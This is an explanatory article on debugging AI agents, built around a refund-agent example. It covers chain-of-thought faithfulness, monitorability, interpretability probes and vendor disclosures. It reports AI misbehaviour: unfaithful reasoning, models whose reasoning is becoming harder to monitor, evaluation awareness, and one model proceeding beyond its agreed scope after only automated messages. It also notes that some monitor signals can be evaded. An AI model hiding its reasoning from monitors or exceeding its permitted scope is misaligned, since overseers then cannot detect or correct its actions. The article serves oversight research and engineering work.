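If a manager asks the agent the next day why it paid, the model writes a new answer from the history of the run, so that answer can't have affected the payment. If the history no longer includes the original reasoning, the model has only the prompts and tool results, which the manager could read too. It may well cite the policy even if the agent wouldn't have paid without the customer's angry message, because the policy is the most plausible reason on record. Such explanations still have some value. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*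 (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites a study of 18 frontier models by Mayne and colleagues, who argue that models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, sort the evidence into four tiers by its distance from the model's computation. The closest tier is the internal computation itself, followed by the raw chain of thought, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation that a user sees. A summary can remove hesitation and self-correction and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Many customers receive only a summary, so an engineer should check which tier the trace contains before drawing conclusions from it.

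### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is how well a chain of thought reflects what determined the model's behaviour. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a given behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. The observer, or monitor, is usually another language model.

A monitor can miss a wrong refund when the agent's reasoning is faithful and catch one when it is unfaithful. Suppose the refund agent pays because of the old policy and says so in its reasoning. The reasoning is faithful, but a monitor without the current policy will find nothing wrong. If the agent instead pays because the customer is angry, but writes that the policy allows the refund, its reasoning is unfaithful. A monitor with the current policy can still catch the payment.

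Li, Ma and colleagues ran an experiment in each direction. In the first, DeepSeek-14B, an open model, analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with identifying a flaw, and suppressed it. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is modest evidence that the reasoning and the verdict shared a cause inside the model.

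A jury of three OpenAI models then graded each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, yet its grades were right only 42 percent of the time. Grading every analysis "correct" would have been right 53 percent of the time. In one case, the model wrote that null characters hidden in a piece of text could cause a buffer overflow. The jury accepted this unanimously, but two human reviewers rejected it because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. People could do the task better with the same material. The two reviewers' grades agreed moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.56), while the jury's agreement with either reviewer was about 0.15.

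In the second experiment, the researchers asked the same model multiple-choice questions and added a claim that an expert endorsed a wrong option. In 48 cases, the model switched from the right answer to the endorsed one. A GPT-5.4 monitor correctly told apart the changed and unchanged answers in a set of 22. But seven attempts to locate the expert's influence inside the model failed, so the researchers could not check whether the reasoning described that influence accurately.

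Neither experiment fully separates the two properties. Li, Ma and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the security reasoning was faithful, and stronger monitors than their jury now exist. In the second experiment, the monitor had the correct answers, and a rule that looked only at the final answer would have done just as well. The experiments still support the paper's main argument that evidence for one property doesn't establish the other. For example, a monitor may miss a fault because it is too weak, even if the reasoning is faithful.

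The paper therefore proposes that anyone making a claim about written reasoning list the links the claim depends on and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. In its example, a university may use a monitor to flag answers swayed by an expert's name, but may not show students the reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer. By the same logic, a retailer could have enough evidence to use the refund agent's reasoning to flag payments for review, but not enough to send that reasoning to customers as the grounds for a decision.

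### How researchers test faithfulness

In the most common test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint, find the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023, and many later studies have confirmed that models often leave out something that influenced their answers.

A company can run the same test on its own agent. Suppose the retailer sends 100 refund requests through a test environment, then sends them again with a note that the customer is "highly valued", which should make no difference under the policy. The agent pays 10 refunds without the note and 40 with it. If the note never prevents a payment, it caused about 30 of the 40. Suppose the agent's reasoning mentions the note in 24 of those 40. Even if all 24 are among the 30 payments the note caused, the reasoning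 left out the note in at least 6 of the 30, or one in five.

In Li, Ma and colleagues' experiment, 73 percent of the chains of thought examined referred to the expert, but a reference doesn't show how much the expert's view mattered. The test also covers only influences that somebody thought to plant.

Another test is to alter the reasoning and let the model continue from the altered version. If the answer stays the same, it didn't depend on the original text. The test requires editing the raw chain of thought, which is easy with an open model but often impossible with one accessed through a vendor's API.

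Davies and Bearman match the tests to three ways in which reasoning can be unfaithful:

| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model has already settled on an answer, and the text is a justification | Plant a hint and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model needs to write in order to reach the answer, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter or remove the reasoning and check whether performance falls as expected |
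| The exact wording carries information that a reader can't see | Reword the reasoning, keep its meaning, and check whether performance falls |

No single test covers all three, so a vendor that quotes one faithfulness score should also explain which test produced it.

### When does the model settle on its answer?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared when a model commits to an answer internally with when its written reasoning reaches that answer. They gave nine open models problems from seven benchmarks in mathematics, logic, planning and science. After each written reasoning step, they used a technique called the logit lens to estimate which answer the model's internal state favoured. They counted the model as committed once the correct answer had a probability above 30 percent.

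The internal signal and the text matched on 61.9 percent of steps. In 58.0 percent of the mismatches, the internal signal had stopped changing but the text continued as if the model were still deliberating. Replacing the text of these steps changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is consistent with no effect.

The scores behind the 61.9 percent average vary oddly. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, four of the models score about 90 percent and the other five between 13 and 25 percent. Qwen2.5 scores 90 percent in its 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions but 19 percent in the 14-billion version. There is no obvious reason why the middle model would reason so differently, so the method may partly measure something else, such as how each model formats its answers. The result for the planning benchmark ProsQA is more convincing, because all nine models score below 37 percent.

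Text that a model writes after settling on an answer can still be accurate. The refund agent might commit to paying in its first sentence and then list four correct facts about the order. But a long and careful passage doesn't show that the agent weighed the alternatives. Li, Yang and colleagues also found that written reasoning tended to improve accuracy most in the settings where its timing matched the internal signal least. An improvement in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the reasoning is a good record of how the model decided.

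### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Reasoning can also be wrong when the answer is right. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models, the size of 2019's GPT-2, on artificial school mathematics problems in which a program can check every step. On problems no harder than those in training, nearly every correct answer came with valid reasoning. On the hardest problems, which were much harder than those in training, 31.6 percent of the correct answers had invalid reasoning. In more than half of these invalid cases, the form and arithmetic were correct but a step used the wrong quantity, sometimes one that happened to have the right value.

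A refund agent could make the same kind of mistake by counting from the order date when the policy counts from the delivery date. Most requests fall within the limit counted from either date, so the agent usually decides correctly and its reasoning reads well. But it can wrongly refuse a customer whose parcel arrived late. This is a good reason to read the reasoning of some successful runs and compare each step with the policy and the order, rather than judge whether the text sounds sensible.

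Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on reasoning copied from unrelated problems. These models never produced a valid chain of thought but correctly answered 82 percent of problems at the training difficulty. Most of their correct answers were on short problems, and accuracy fell to 20 percent on the longest ones in that range. Models apparently don't need meaningful written reasoning for easy problems, and many of an agent's steps are easy.

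The study doesn't measure faithfulness. Invalid reasoning may accurately record an invalid computation, which would be the best case for an engineer because the text would show the actual mistake.

### What monitoring depends on

Davies and Bearman describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions. If one fails, the later ones matter much less. For each condition, they propose something developers should disclose, and they checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They gave all three companies the same marks.

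| Condition | Proposed disclosure | All three companies |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a chain of thought and needs it for complex reasoning | Access to raw reasoning, and details of the model's architecture, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| People can read it | A legibility score from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| It is faithful | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test, before and after the later stages of training | Partial |
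| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses | Partial |
| Reading the reasoning works better than watching actions alone | Detection rates with actions only, reasoning only, and both | Full |

The first condition may fail even if a model still writes a chain of thought. The model might do more and more of its reasoning internally, and the text would then look much the same but contain less evidence of why it acted.

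Davies and Bearman's table doesn't fully support their conclusion that full disclosure is feasible. They reason that at least one developer has reported on every item, but a "partial" mark can mean that a developer tested a single area or released summaries instead of raw data, so on four of the five items no developer has yet done what they ask. Even developers with full marks can't be compared, because each uses different tasks and measures. A company choosing between models can't currently use these documents to rank them on monitorability.

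### What developers report about recent models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the most detailed results. It reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". In the tests, a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced Astra's answer. The monitor sees only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or all of these.

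OpenAI scores the monitor with g-mean², the share of positive cases it detects multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent of bad runs and clears 90 percent of good ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Even a monitor that scores 0.72 can raise mostly false alarms when bad runs are rare. If the agent pays a forbidden refund in 100 of the retailer's 100,000 runs, this monitor would catch 80 of them and raise 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than 1 percent of its alarms would be real.

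Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths when the monitor saw only the reasoning, and generally lower when the monitor saw everything. Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only actions and outputs. Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, which often omitted the evidence a monitor needs and were more often empty or nearly empty. Longer reasoning closed much of the gap, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a reason that looked independent of the patient. Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than its predecessor's did, and someone investigating them would have learned more from the answers than from the reasoning.

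OpenAI also measures controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as writing only in lower case. Low controllability is reassuring because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. High controllability removes that reassurance, but it doesn't show that a model is hiding anything.

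OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it behaves better. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of its predecessor's. But Astra is harder to monitor, so part of the drop could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The monitor probably missed few conspicuous acts such as deleting data, which OpenAI expects monitors to catch from actions alone, but it could have missed a larger share of subtle ones.

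The cause of the decline is unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of a "looped" architecture, which lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down. They worried mainly that other companies would copy the design and take it further. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has not categorically confirmed that Astra uses this design. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain the rise in controllability. It found that the rise was correlated with Astra's growing ability to do tasks with no written reasoning.

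Google DeepMind gives a milder account of Gemini 4 Argon, from October 2026. Davies and Bearman quote the company as calling the model's monitorability "more challenging compared to past models" but its reasoning "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". After accounting for length, the company found controllability no higher than in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even so, its alignment team wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that it is preparing for a time when monitoring the chain of thought no longer works.

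Anthropic reported a slight increase in controllability for Claude Mythos 5.1, and Davies and Bearman add that its recent system cards consistently record some unfaithful reasoning, although the more powerful models do better. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic examined the model's internal processing as well as its text. Investigators used interpretability tools to check whether the model treated an audit as a test and let this shape a choice, the blogger cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. They found this in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

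These are mostly companies' reports about themselves, but the UK government's AI Security Institute has seen the same trend in its tests of unreleased models. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in those tests.

### What the reasoning adds to the actions

An agent's written reasoning is still useful. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that could see only actions. OpenAI has also said that its monitoring of reasoning would probably have caught the agents in the Hugging Face incident if it had been running.

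An agent's written reasoning can help explain actions that are otherwise ambiguous. The Astra system card describes an AI Security Institute test in which Astra worked on simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra often asked the user for permission before acting outside the agreed scope, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some runs, its raw reasoning showed that it had recognized the messages as automated. Its actions alone would have suggested that it mistook them for approval. Clearer messages might help an agent that makes that mistake, but one that recognizes the messages as automated and proceeds anyway needs a permission system it can't override.

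### What can an engineer infer?

If the refund agent's reasoning cites the 60-day limit, the engineer has a good first hypothesis and can quickly check part of it by looking in the trace to see whether the prompt contained a policy with that limit. The engineer still needs the replays to determine whether the policy caused the payment, and they work even when the reasoning is unfaithful or the provider withholds it.

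An omission from an agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence of why it acted than a statement is. The customer's anger may still have mattered even if it never appears in the reasoning. An empty chain of thought doesn't show the cause either, and may only mean that the step was easy for the model.

If an agent writes a sentence such as "this policy is dated last year, but I will use it", someone should review it immediately. The sentence is enough reason to hold the payment, because a false alarm takes a few minutes of someone's time. It also suggests that a reminder to check dates won't fix the problem, because the agent had already detected the date. The absence of such a sentence isn't enough reason to approve a payment, so the check on large refunds should compare the amount with the current policy rather than rely on the agent's reasoning.

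An engineer who adapts a model should also avoid training it to produce reasoning that looks acceptable. Davies and Bearman warn that penalizing particular content in a chain of thought can teach a model to omit its bad intentions from the reasoning but still act on them. Even without such training, a new model version can change how much the reasoning reveals, as Astra did. The retailer should therefore repeat its test with the "highly valued" note after each update and count how many of the payments caused by the note have reasoning that mentions it.

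## Does debugging an agent require looking inside the model?

Since the refund agent's written reasoning can leave out what led to the payment, an engineer might look for the cause in the model's internal computation. Huo and colleagues would start with the trajectory, which they compare to the execution trace a programmer inspects when a conventional program fails. Every agent produces a trajectory, so the same methods can work for a coding agent and a loan agent, and for agents built on closed models whose internals only the provider can see. The prompts, actions and results remain available even if the provider encrypts the reasoning.

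In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues argue for several layers of evidence, including the model's internals. They too want interpretability to follow the agent's trajectory, and they criticize existing methods for explaining only single outputs. Raza and colleagues noticed the same bias in their survey. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether evidence from inside the model adds enough to justify the access and effort it requires.

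### ATLIS and its hospital case

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues call their framework ATLIS, the Agentic Trajectory and Layered Interpretability Stack. It combines five layers of analysis with five stages of an agent's life: before deployment, deployment, normal operation, incident response and learning afterwards. Vector Institute's *Agentic Lifecycle & Integrated Interpretability Stack for Agentic Systems*, a chart from the Canadian research institute where the work began, gives a task for each of the 25 combinations. These are the tasks for incident response, applied to the refund run:

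| Layer | Task after an incident | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Behavioural monitoring | Judge how serious the failure is and isolate the actions that contributed | Pick out the search at step 4 and the payment at step 9 |
| 2. Circuit analysis | Trace the failure to activity inside the model | Find the internal activity behind the payment request |
| 3. Abstraction bridging | Link that activity to errors in reasoning, planning or memory | Connect it to the agent's reliance on the old policy |
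| 4. Multi-agent analysis | Establish whether one agent failed or several failed together | Check whether the fraud-check agent contributed |
| 5. Safety and alignment | Contain the harm and bring in a person | Stop further payments |

Layer 1 runs continuously and uses few resources, while the circuit analysis in layer 2 needs many more and is done only after an incident. A company that rents a closed model can do most of this, but not layer 2 or the half of layer 3 that depends on it.

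In the case study, a system's referrals of patients to palliative care start to diverge from what its operators expect. Layer 1 flags the drift, layers 2 to 4 trace it to a handoff and to how the system weighted its memories, and layer 5 alerts a clinician. The conference slides describe this as "grounding in practice" but name no hospital and give no data. A draft project page from the Vector Institute calls its hospital example "illustrative", so the case is almost certainly hypothetical.

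It is also an odd example to use in arguing for looking inside a model. A handoff is a message between components, which a trace can record. If the harness chooses which memories go into the prompt, ordinary software also handles the weighting. An engineer with a log of memory reads and handoffs might find both causes without circuit analysis.

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for its effect on the output. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players:

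φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, v(S) is the model's output given only the features in group S, and the sum covers every group that doesn't include feature i. The score φᵢ is the average change in the output when feature i joins a group. This works well for a single prediction, such as whether a job advert is for an IT role, because a classifier can still classify the advert when some of its words are missing.

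In their earlier paper, Zhu and colleagues explain why it works badly for an agent's components. Suppose the refund agent needs its search tool, its model and its payment tool to complete a request. Then v is 1 when all three are present and 0 for every smaller group, and the formula gives each component a score of one third. The scores would be the same even if the search tool always returned last year's policy, because the agent would still complete its requests.

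Attribution makes more sense for a single step. An engineer could treat the policy, the customer's message and the order details in the step 9 prompt as features, and measure how much each raises the probability of a payment. The policy would probably score highest, but the engineer could get much the same evidence by replaying the run with a different policy.

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution with reading traces. For a simple classifier of job adverts, attributions stayed stable when the researchers perturbed the data, with a rank correlation of 0.86. For agents, the researchers had GPT-5 check 50 airline customer service runs for six kinds of violation. They then trained a small model to predict from those results whether a run succeeded, and applied SHAP, an attribution method, to that model. SHAP could rank the kinds of violation by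 overall importance, but it couldn't locate the failure in any one run.

It could not have done so, because its input was six yes-or-no marks per run with no information about steps. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how attribution would perform on an agent's own prompts. The evidence for the alternative is also weak. GPT-5 found that the agent had lost track of the state of the task in 52.6 percent of failed runs and 19.4 percent of successful ones. These percentages match 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, but the paper reports 22 failures and 28 successes. With six categories to compare, chance could easily produce one difference of this size.

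### Linear probes

A language model represents each token, at each of its layers, as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads one of these lists:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

- h is the list of activations at one layer and one token.
- w is a list of weights of the same length, which the probe learns from labelled examples. The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results.
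- b is a single number that shifts the total up or down.
- The sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any total z into a number between 0 and 1.
- p is the estimated probability of whatever the labels describe, such as "this run will fail".

For example, if a probe reads only two activations, h = (2, −1), with weights w = (1.5, 0.5) and bias b = −1, the total is 1.5, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.82. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) fits a probe like this at every step of an agent's run to separate successful trajectories from failing ones.

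An accurate probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To test that, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

An accurate probe may also be detecting something less useful than its label suggests. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) warns that trace length and problem difficulty also predict the outcome. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that solves one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate, without looking at the run, has an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, and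 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Within either task, the same predictor has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because it gives every run the same score.

They then probed the models behind two open coding agents, using ten attempts at each of 500 tasks. During the first ten turns, the probes' average AUROC within a task was 0.509 for one agent and 0.513 for the other. When they pooled runs from all tasks, a predictor that used only the length of the run so far beat the best probe for the one agent on which they compared the two. The activations did almost perfectly encode that length and which code repository the agent was working on.

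These results rule out a strong early signal in the kind of activations the study tested, but not a weak one. For one of the agents, the study could reliably detect a signal with an AUROC of about 0.55 or higher. Stopping bad runs early would have helped only at an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93. The study tested prediction while the agent was still working, which is harder than diagnosing a finished run.

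### Probing a second model

A company can also give the trace, as text, to an open model that it runs itself, and probe that model. This works even if the agent's own model is closed, but the results are evidence about the trajectory rather than about what happened inside the agent.

In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) used this approach to detect harmful runs. They took pairs of runs with identical messages and actions that differed only in whether the description of the tool the agent called was missing some information. Guard models, which label content as safe or unsafe, did no better than chance at ranking the unsafe run higher. A simple readout of the same guards' activations ranked the pairs correctly up to 94 percent of the time. When the researchers instead edited the description of a tool the agent never called, the readout's accuracy fell to near chance, as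 it should.

They then built a full detector, TACIT. On six benchmarks, a linear probe averaged a macro-F1 score of 80.7 (a measure that balances missed cases and false alarms across both labels), and a refined version reached 86.2. The best existing guard scored 62.3. But TACIT had trained on other runs from the same benchmarks. When Jiao and Anderson excluded each benchmark from training in turn, the refined version's lead shrank to 65.7 against 61.1. On one benchmark, TraceSafe, its score dropped from 86.5 to 48.3, about the same as random guessing. A retailer with no labelled failures of its own should expect results closer to those on the excluded benchmarks.

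In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) probed small models acting as judges on the Who&When benchmark. With Qwen 7B, the best prompt found the decisive error step in 14.3 percent of algorithm-designed runs, while a probe on the same model found it in 47.6 percent. They conclude that the model has the information but fails to express it. The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the probe learned from labelled failures and the prompted model saw none. If they also chose the best-scoring layer on the test runs, the probe's score would be too high.

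Looking inside a small model didn't find the step more often than prompting a large one. GPT-5.6 Terra, with an ordinary prompt, found it in 52.4 percent of the same runs. The percentages imply 63 test runs, so it beat the probe by only three runs. The probe may still suit a company that can't send its traces to an outside provider.

### Sparse autoencoders

Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one takes part in representing many things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of features from a large dictionary:

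h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction in activation space, and each z measures how strongly that feature is present. Training forces nearly all the z values to zero for any one token, so that the few active features are more likely to correspond to recognizable concepts, such as a postal address.

The clearest production use of interpretability is at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes how the interpretability company built a filter to find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to Rakuten's agents, so that Rakuten could remove them before further processing. An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message alongside the main model. A sparse autoencoder converts Llama's activations into 32,768 possible features, and a classifier uses those features to label each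 token. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained the classifier on invented messages and tested it on real ones.

The filter had an F1 score of 96 percent, compared with 51 percent when Goodfire simply prompted the same Llama model. It cost between 10 and 500 times less than large LLM judges with similar accuracy. It also generalized from synthetic to real messages better than probes on raw activations did. But a smaller conventional model, fine-tuned on the task, found as many items when only exact matches counted and more when partial matches did too. Goodfire says fine-tuning is the better choice for some purposes. The advantage of probes is that adding another to a model that is already running costs almost nothing.

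Goodfire was surprised that the autoencoder helped at all, since most earlier comparisons had found no gain over raw activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) also found an advantage for autoencoder features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave its autoencoder research lower priority in March 2025 after negative results. The researcher Sam Marks objects that even a perfect dictionary of concepts might not make better classifiers, so those tests don't settle whether the features describe the model well. His objection matters more to an engineer trying to understand a fault than to one choosing a filter, who cares about classification accuracy.

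An autoencoder could help explain a behaviour that recurs across many runs. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) looks for features that predict whether an agent will call a tool, and uses them to estimate a built-in bias towards calling tools unnecessarily. It then tests this diagnosis by shifting the activations to counter the bias.

### Circuit tracing and descriptions in words

While a probe or a feature describes one point in the computation, circuit tracing tries to connect several points into a path from input to output. A researcher identifies components that seem to matter, works out which ones feed into others, and changes or disables some of them to see whether the output changes as predicted. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) uses this method to study the decision to call a tool. It relies on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but describe what a layer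 does to its input.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues applied a similar approach to their judge models. They identified attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that concentrated on the faulty step, and others that determined the step number in the answer. They then used the step that the first group concentrated on to adjust the second group's output. For Qwen 7B, this raised accuracy from 14.3 to 30.2 percent on the algorithm-designed runs. The path they altered covers one answer from one model call, whereas the refund run has 13.

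Activation oracles are meant to be easier to use. An oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain English. An engineer could ask whether the refund agent was treating the policy as current. The oracle's answer is also generated text and can be fluent but wrong, so the engineer needs to check it with an experiment. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) cites a March 2026 post by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda titled "Current activation oracles are hard to use".

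### What did the internal methods beat?

The gains look different depending on the comparison:

| Use | Internal method | Compared with a model not trained on the same examples | Compared with a simpler or conventionally trained method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data at Rakuten (Goodfire) | 96% F1 | Same model, prompted: 51% | Fine-tuned smaller model: equal on exact matches, better on partial ones |
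| Harmful runs (Jiao and Anderson) | 80.7 to 86.2 macro-F1 | Best guard model: 62.3 | Fully fine-tuned version of the same model: about equal |
| Faulty step (Zheng, Wu and colleagues) | 47.6% | Same model, prompted: 14.3%. GPT-5.6 Terra: 52.4% | Not tested |
| Early failure, within a task (Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues) | 0.509 to 0.513 AUROC | Guessing: 0.5 | Length of the run so far: about 0.50 |

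Much of the improvement in the first two rows seems to come from training on labelled examples, since conventional training did about as well. The internal methods still take less compute to train and run. Full fine-tuning adjusted roughly a million times more parameters than TACIT's probe did, and took about six times as long.

Model developers also look inside their models when they assess a new release. Anthropic did this to check whether Claude Mythos 5.2 treated an audit as a test. It published a comparison with the previous model, which shows a change between versions but not how many cases where the model did so an investigator would have found from the text alone.

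### What stands in the way?

Most companies rent their agents' models and have no access to the activations. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also had no access to activations for most public collections of agent runs, so their probe results cover only two models.

Even a company with full access would struggle to store every activation. One of those two models has 40 layers, each with 2,048 activations per token. At two bytes per activation, each token takes about 164 kilobytes. A refund run of 10,000 tokens would need 1.6 gigabytes, compared with about 40 kilobytes for its text, and 100,000 runs would need 164 terabytes. Keeping one layer at the last token of each step would reduce this to about 50 kilobytes per run, but the engineer would have to know in advance which layer to keep.

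A better option is to store the exact tokens and recompute the activations when someone needs them, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did. The company must then keep the old version of the model for as long as it keeps the traces. Long runs remain difficult because of the memory they use. The researchers excluded runs of more than 16,000 tokens for this reason, which left one of their agents with 142 usable tasks out of 203.

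Linear probes may also become less useful as models reason for longer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict the success of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, at its high reasoning setting. In one test, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64, while a small neural network using the same activations reached 0.76. However, the neural network did worse than the linear probe at predicting success rates.

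It is also hard to connect a model's features to a business decision. A model might have features for dates, refunds and company policies, but the retailer's rule is that a refund must comply with the policy in force on the day of the request. Someone has to work out which combination of features corresponds to that rule, and then show that it still does after the next model update. Zhu and colleagues point out that combining evidence is also difficult, because attention weights refer to tokens, execution logs refer to actions, and there is no common scale for judging which contributed more to a failure.

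### Which faults justify looking inside?

Internal evidence is most useful when the trace shows that the model had the right information and still did the wrong thing. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studies one such fault, in which agents hallucinate elements of a web page. If the page in the prompt has no "Confirm" button and the agent tries to click one, correcting the search results or the tool's code won't help. Internal evidence also suits recurring behaviours, such as unnecessary tool calls, because thousands of runs can supply the labelled examples that a probe needs. It is even more useful to a company that trains its own model, since the company can act on what it finds.

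The refund failure is mostly a retrieval fault. The model received last year's policy and applied it, and replays with the current policy can show that the same model declines to pay. A detailed account of how the model got from the policy's text to the payment request wouldn't help the engineer decide whether to change the search query, the ranking of results or the document store.

A probe might still help if the agent's reasoning doesn't mention the date, because the engineer can't tell whether the model detected that the policy was old. A reliable probe for "this document is out of date" could suggest whether it did, and so whether a clearer date in the search results is worth trying. But the retailer would need an open model, labelled examples and a separate test to show that the information affected the decision. Before building a probe, it could try the clearer date in 20 replays.

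## What can a company find out about an agent it buys?

A retailer that builds its own refund agent can add a missing span or save the text of every search result. Many companies buy an agent instead, and some of the records they would need then belong to other firms. Suppose the retailer buys its refund agent from a company that sells a platform for building agents. The platform company rents the model from a provider such as OpenAI, and another firm runs the payment service. A typical division looks like this:

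| Firm | What it controls | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model, its training and its safety filters | The prompts it processes and the model's full reasoning | Whether the refund was right |
| Platform company | The harness, the base prompt and often the choice of model | The steps its software runs | The full reasoning, and which of the retailer's policies is in force |
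| Retailer (the deployer) | Its documents, instructions and permissions | Its own records, and any traces the platform shows it | The base prompt, the full reasoning and the model's internals |
| Payment firm | The payment service | The payment request | Why the agent made it |

Who supplies, runs and configures the parts of an agent varies by product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts ChatGPT Agent with HubSpot's Breeze. OpenAI supplies both the model and the harness for ChatGPT Agent, while HubSpot runs the platform for Breeze and customers do much of the configuration. No developer has much control over outside tools.

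A fault can go unnoticed because each firm has only part of the evidence. If the platform company changes how its search ranks documents, the refund agent may start to retrieve last year's policy. The retailer might eventually notice the wrong payments but wouldn't know about the change. The platform company would know, but the payments would look normal in its records. The model provider has the agent's full reasoning but no particular cause to check it.

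### What do vendors publish?

The 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, is a detailed survey of what agent developers disclose. It follows a first edition from 2024 and covers 30 widely used agents: 13 for enterprise workflows, 12 with chat interfaces and 5 that operate a browser. Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields for each one from documentation, websites, demos and other public material. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. They didn't test how the agents behaved. These results matter most to a buyer:

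- 10 agents show detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning.
- 6 show summarized reasoning without detailed traces of tool use.
- 12 have no usage monitoring, or only tell users when they reach a rate limit.
- 4 have a system card (a developer's safety report) about the agent itself, and not only the model beneath it. They are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.
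- The enterprise agents have no public information for 69 of their 104 safety entries, or 66 percent. The share is 60 percent for browser agents and 44 percent for chat agents.

An agent may have a feature even if its entry is blank. The index uses "None found" when the researchers found no public information and "None" when they confirmed that something was absent. Enterprise vendors may give security reports and technical manuals only to customers, which could explain some of the 69 blanks. The figure of 12 agents without proper monitoring is also uncertain, because Staufer and colleagues say they couldn't tell from public sources whether anyone can monitor individual runs of many enterprise agents. A buyer should ask the vendor about the blanks.

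The results are also a year old. The index describes the products as of December 31, 2025, according to AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, and the 2025 edition was still the latest on the index's home page in June 2026. Some vendors have since added features, such as trace export, which Anthropic began testing in October.

### HubSpot's Breeze

HubSpot's Breeze is an example of what a buyer can and can't learn from an enterprise vendor's public material. A customer builds an agent by filling in fields in HubSpot's prompt templates, without writing code. A person makes most of the decisions during design, but once deployed, the agent can start by itself when data changes or an event occurs, and then work without supervision.

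A Breeze agent's actions require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. A retailer that set a refund agent to start whenever a complaint arrived would therefore need to check that refunds still required approval. Staufer and colleagues also found no documented way to stop a running Breeze agent.

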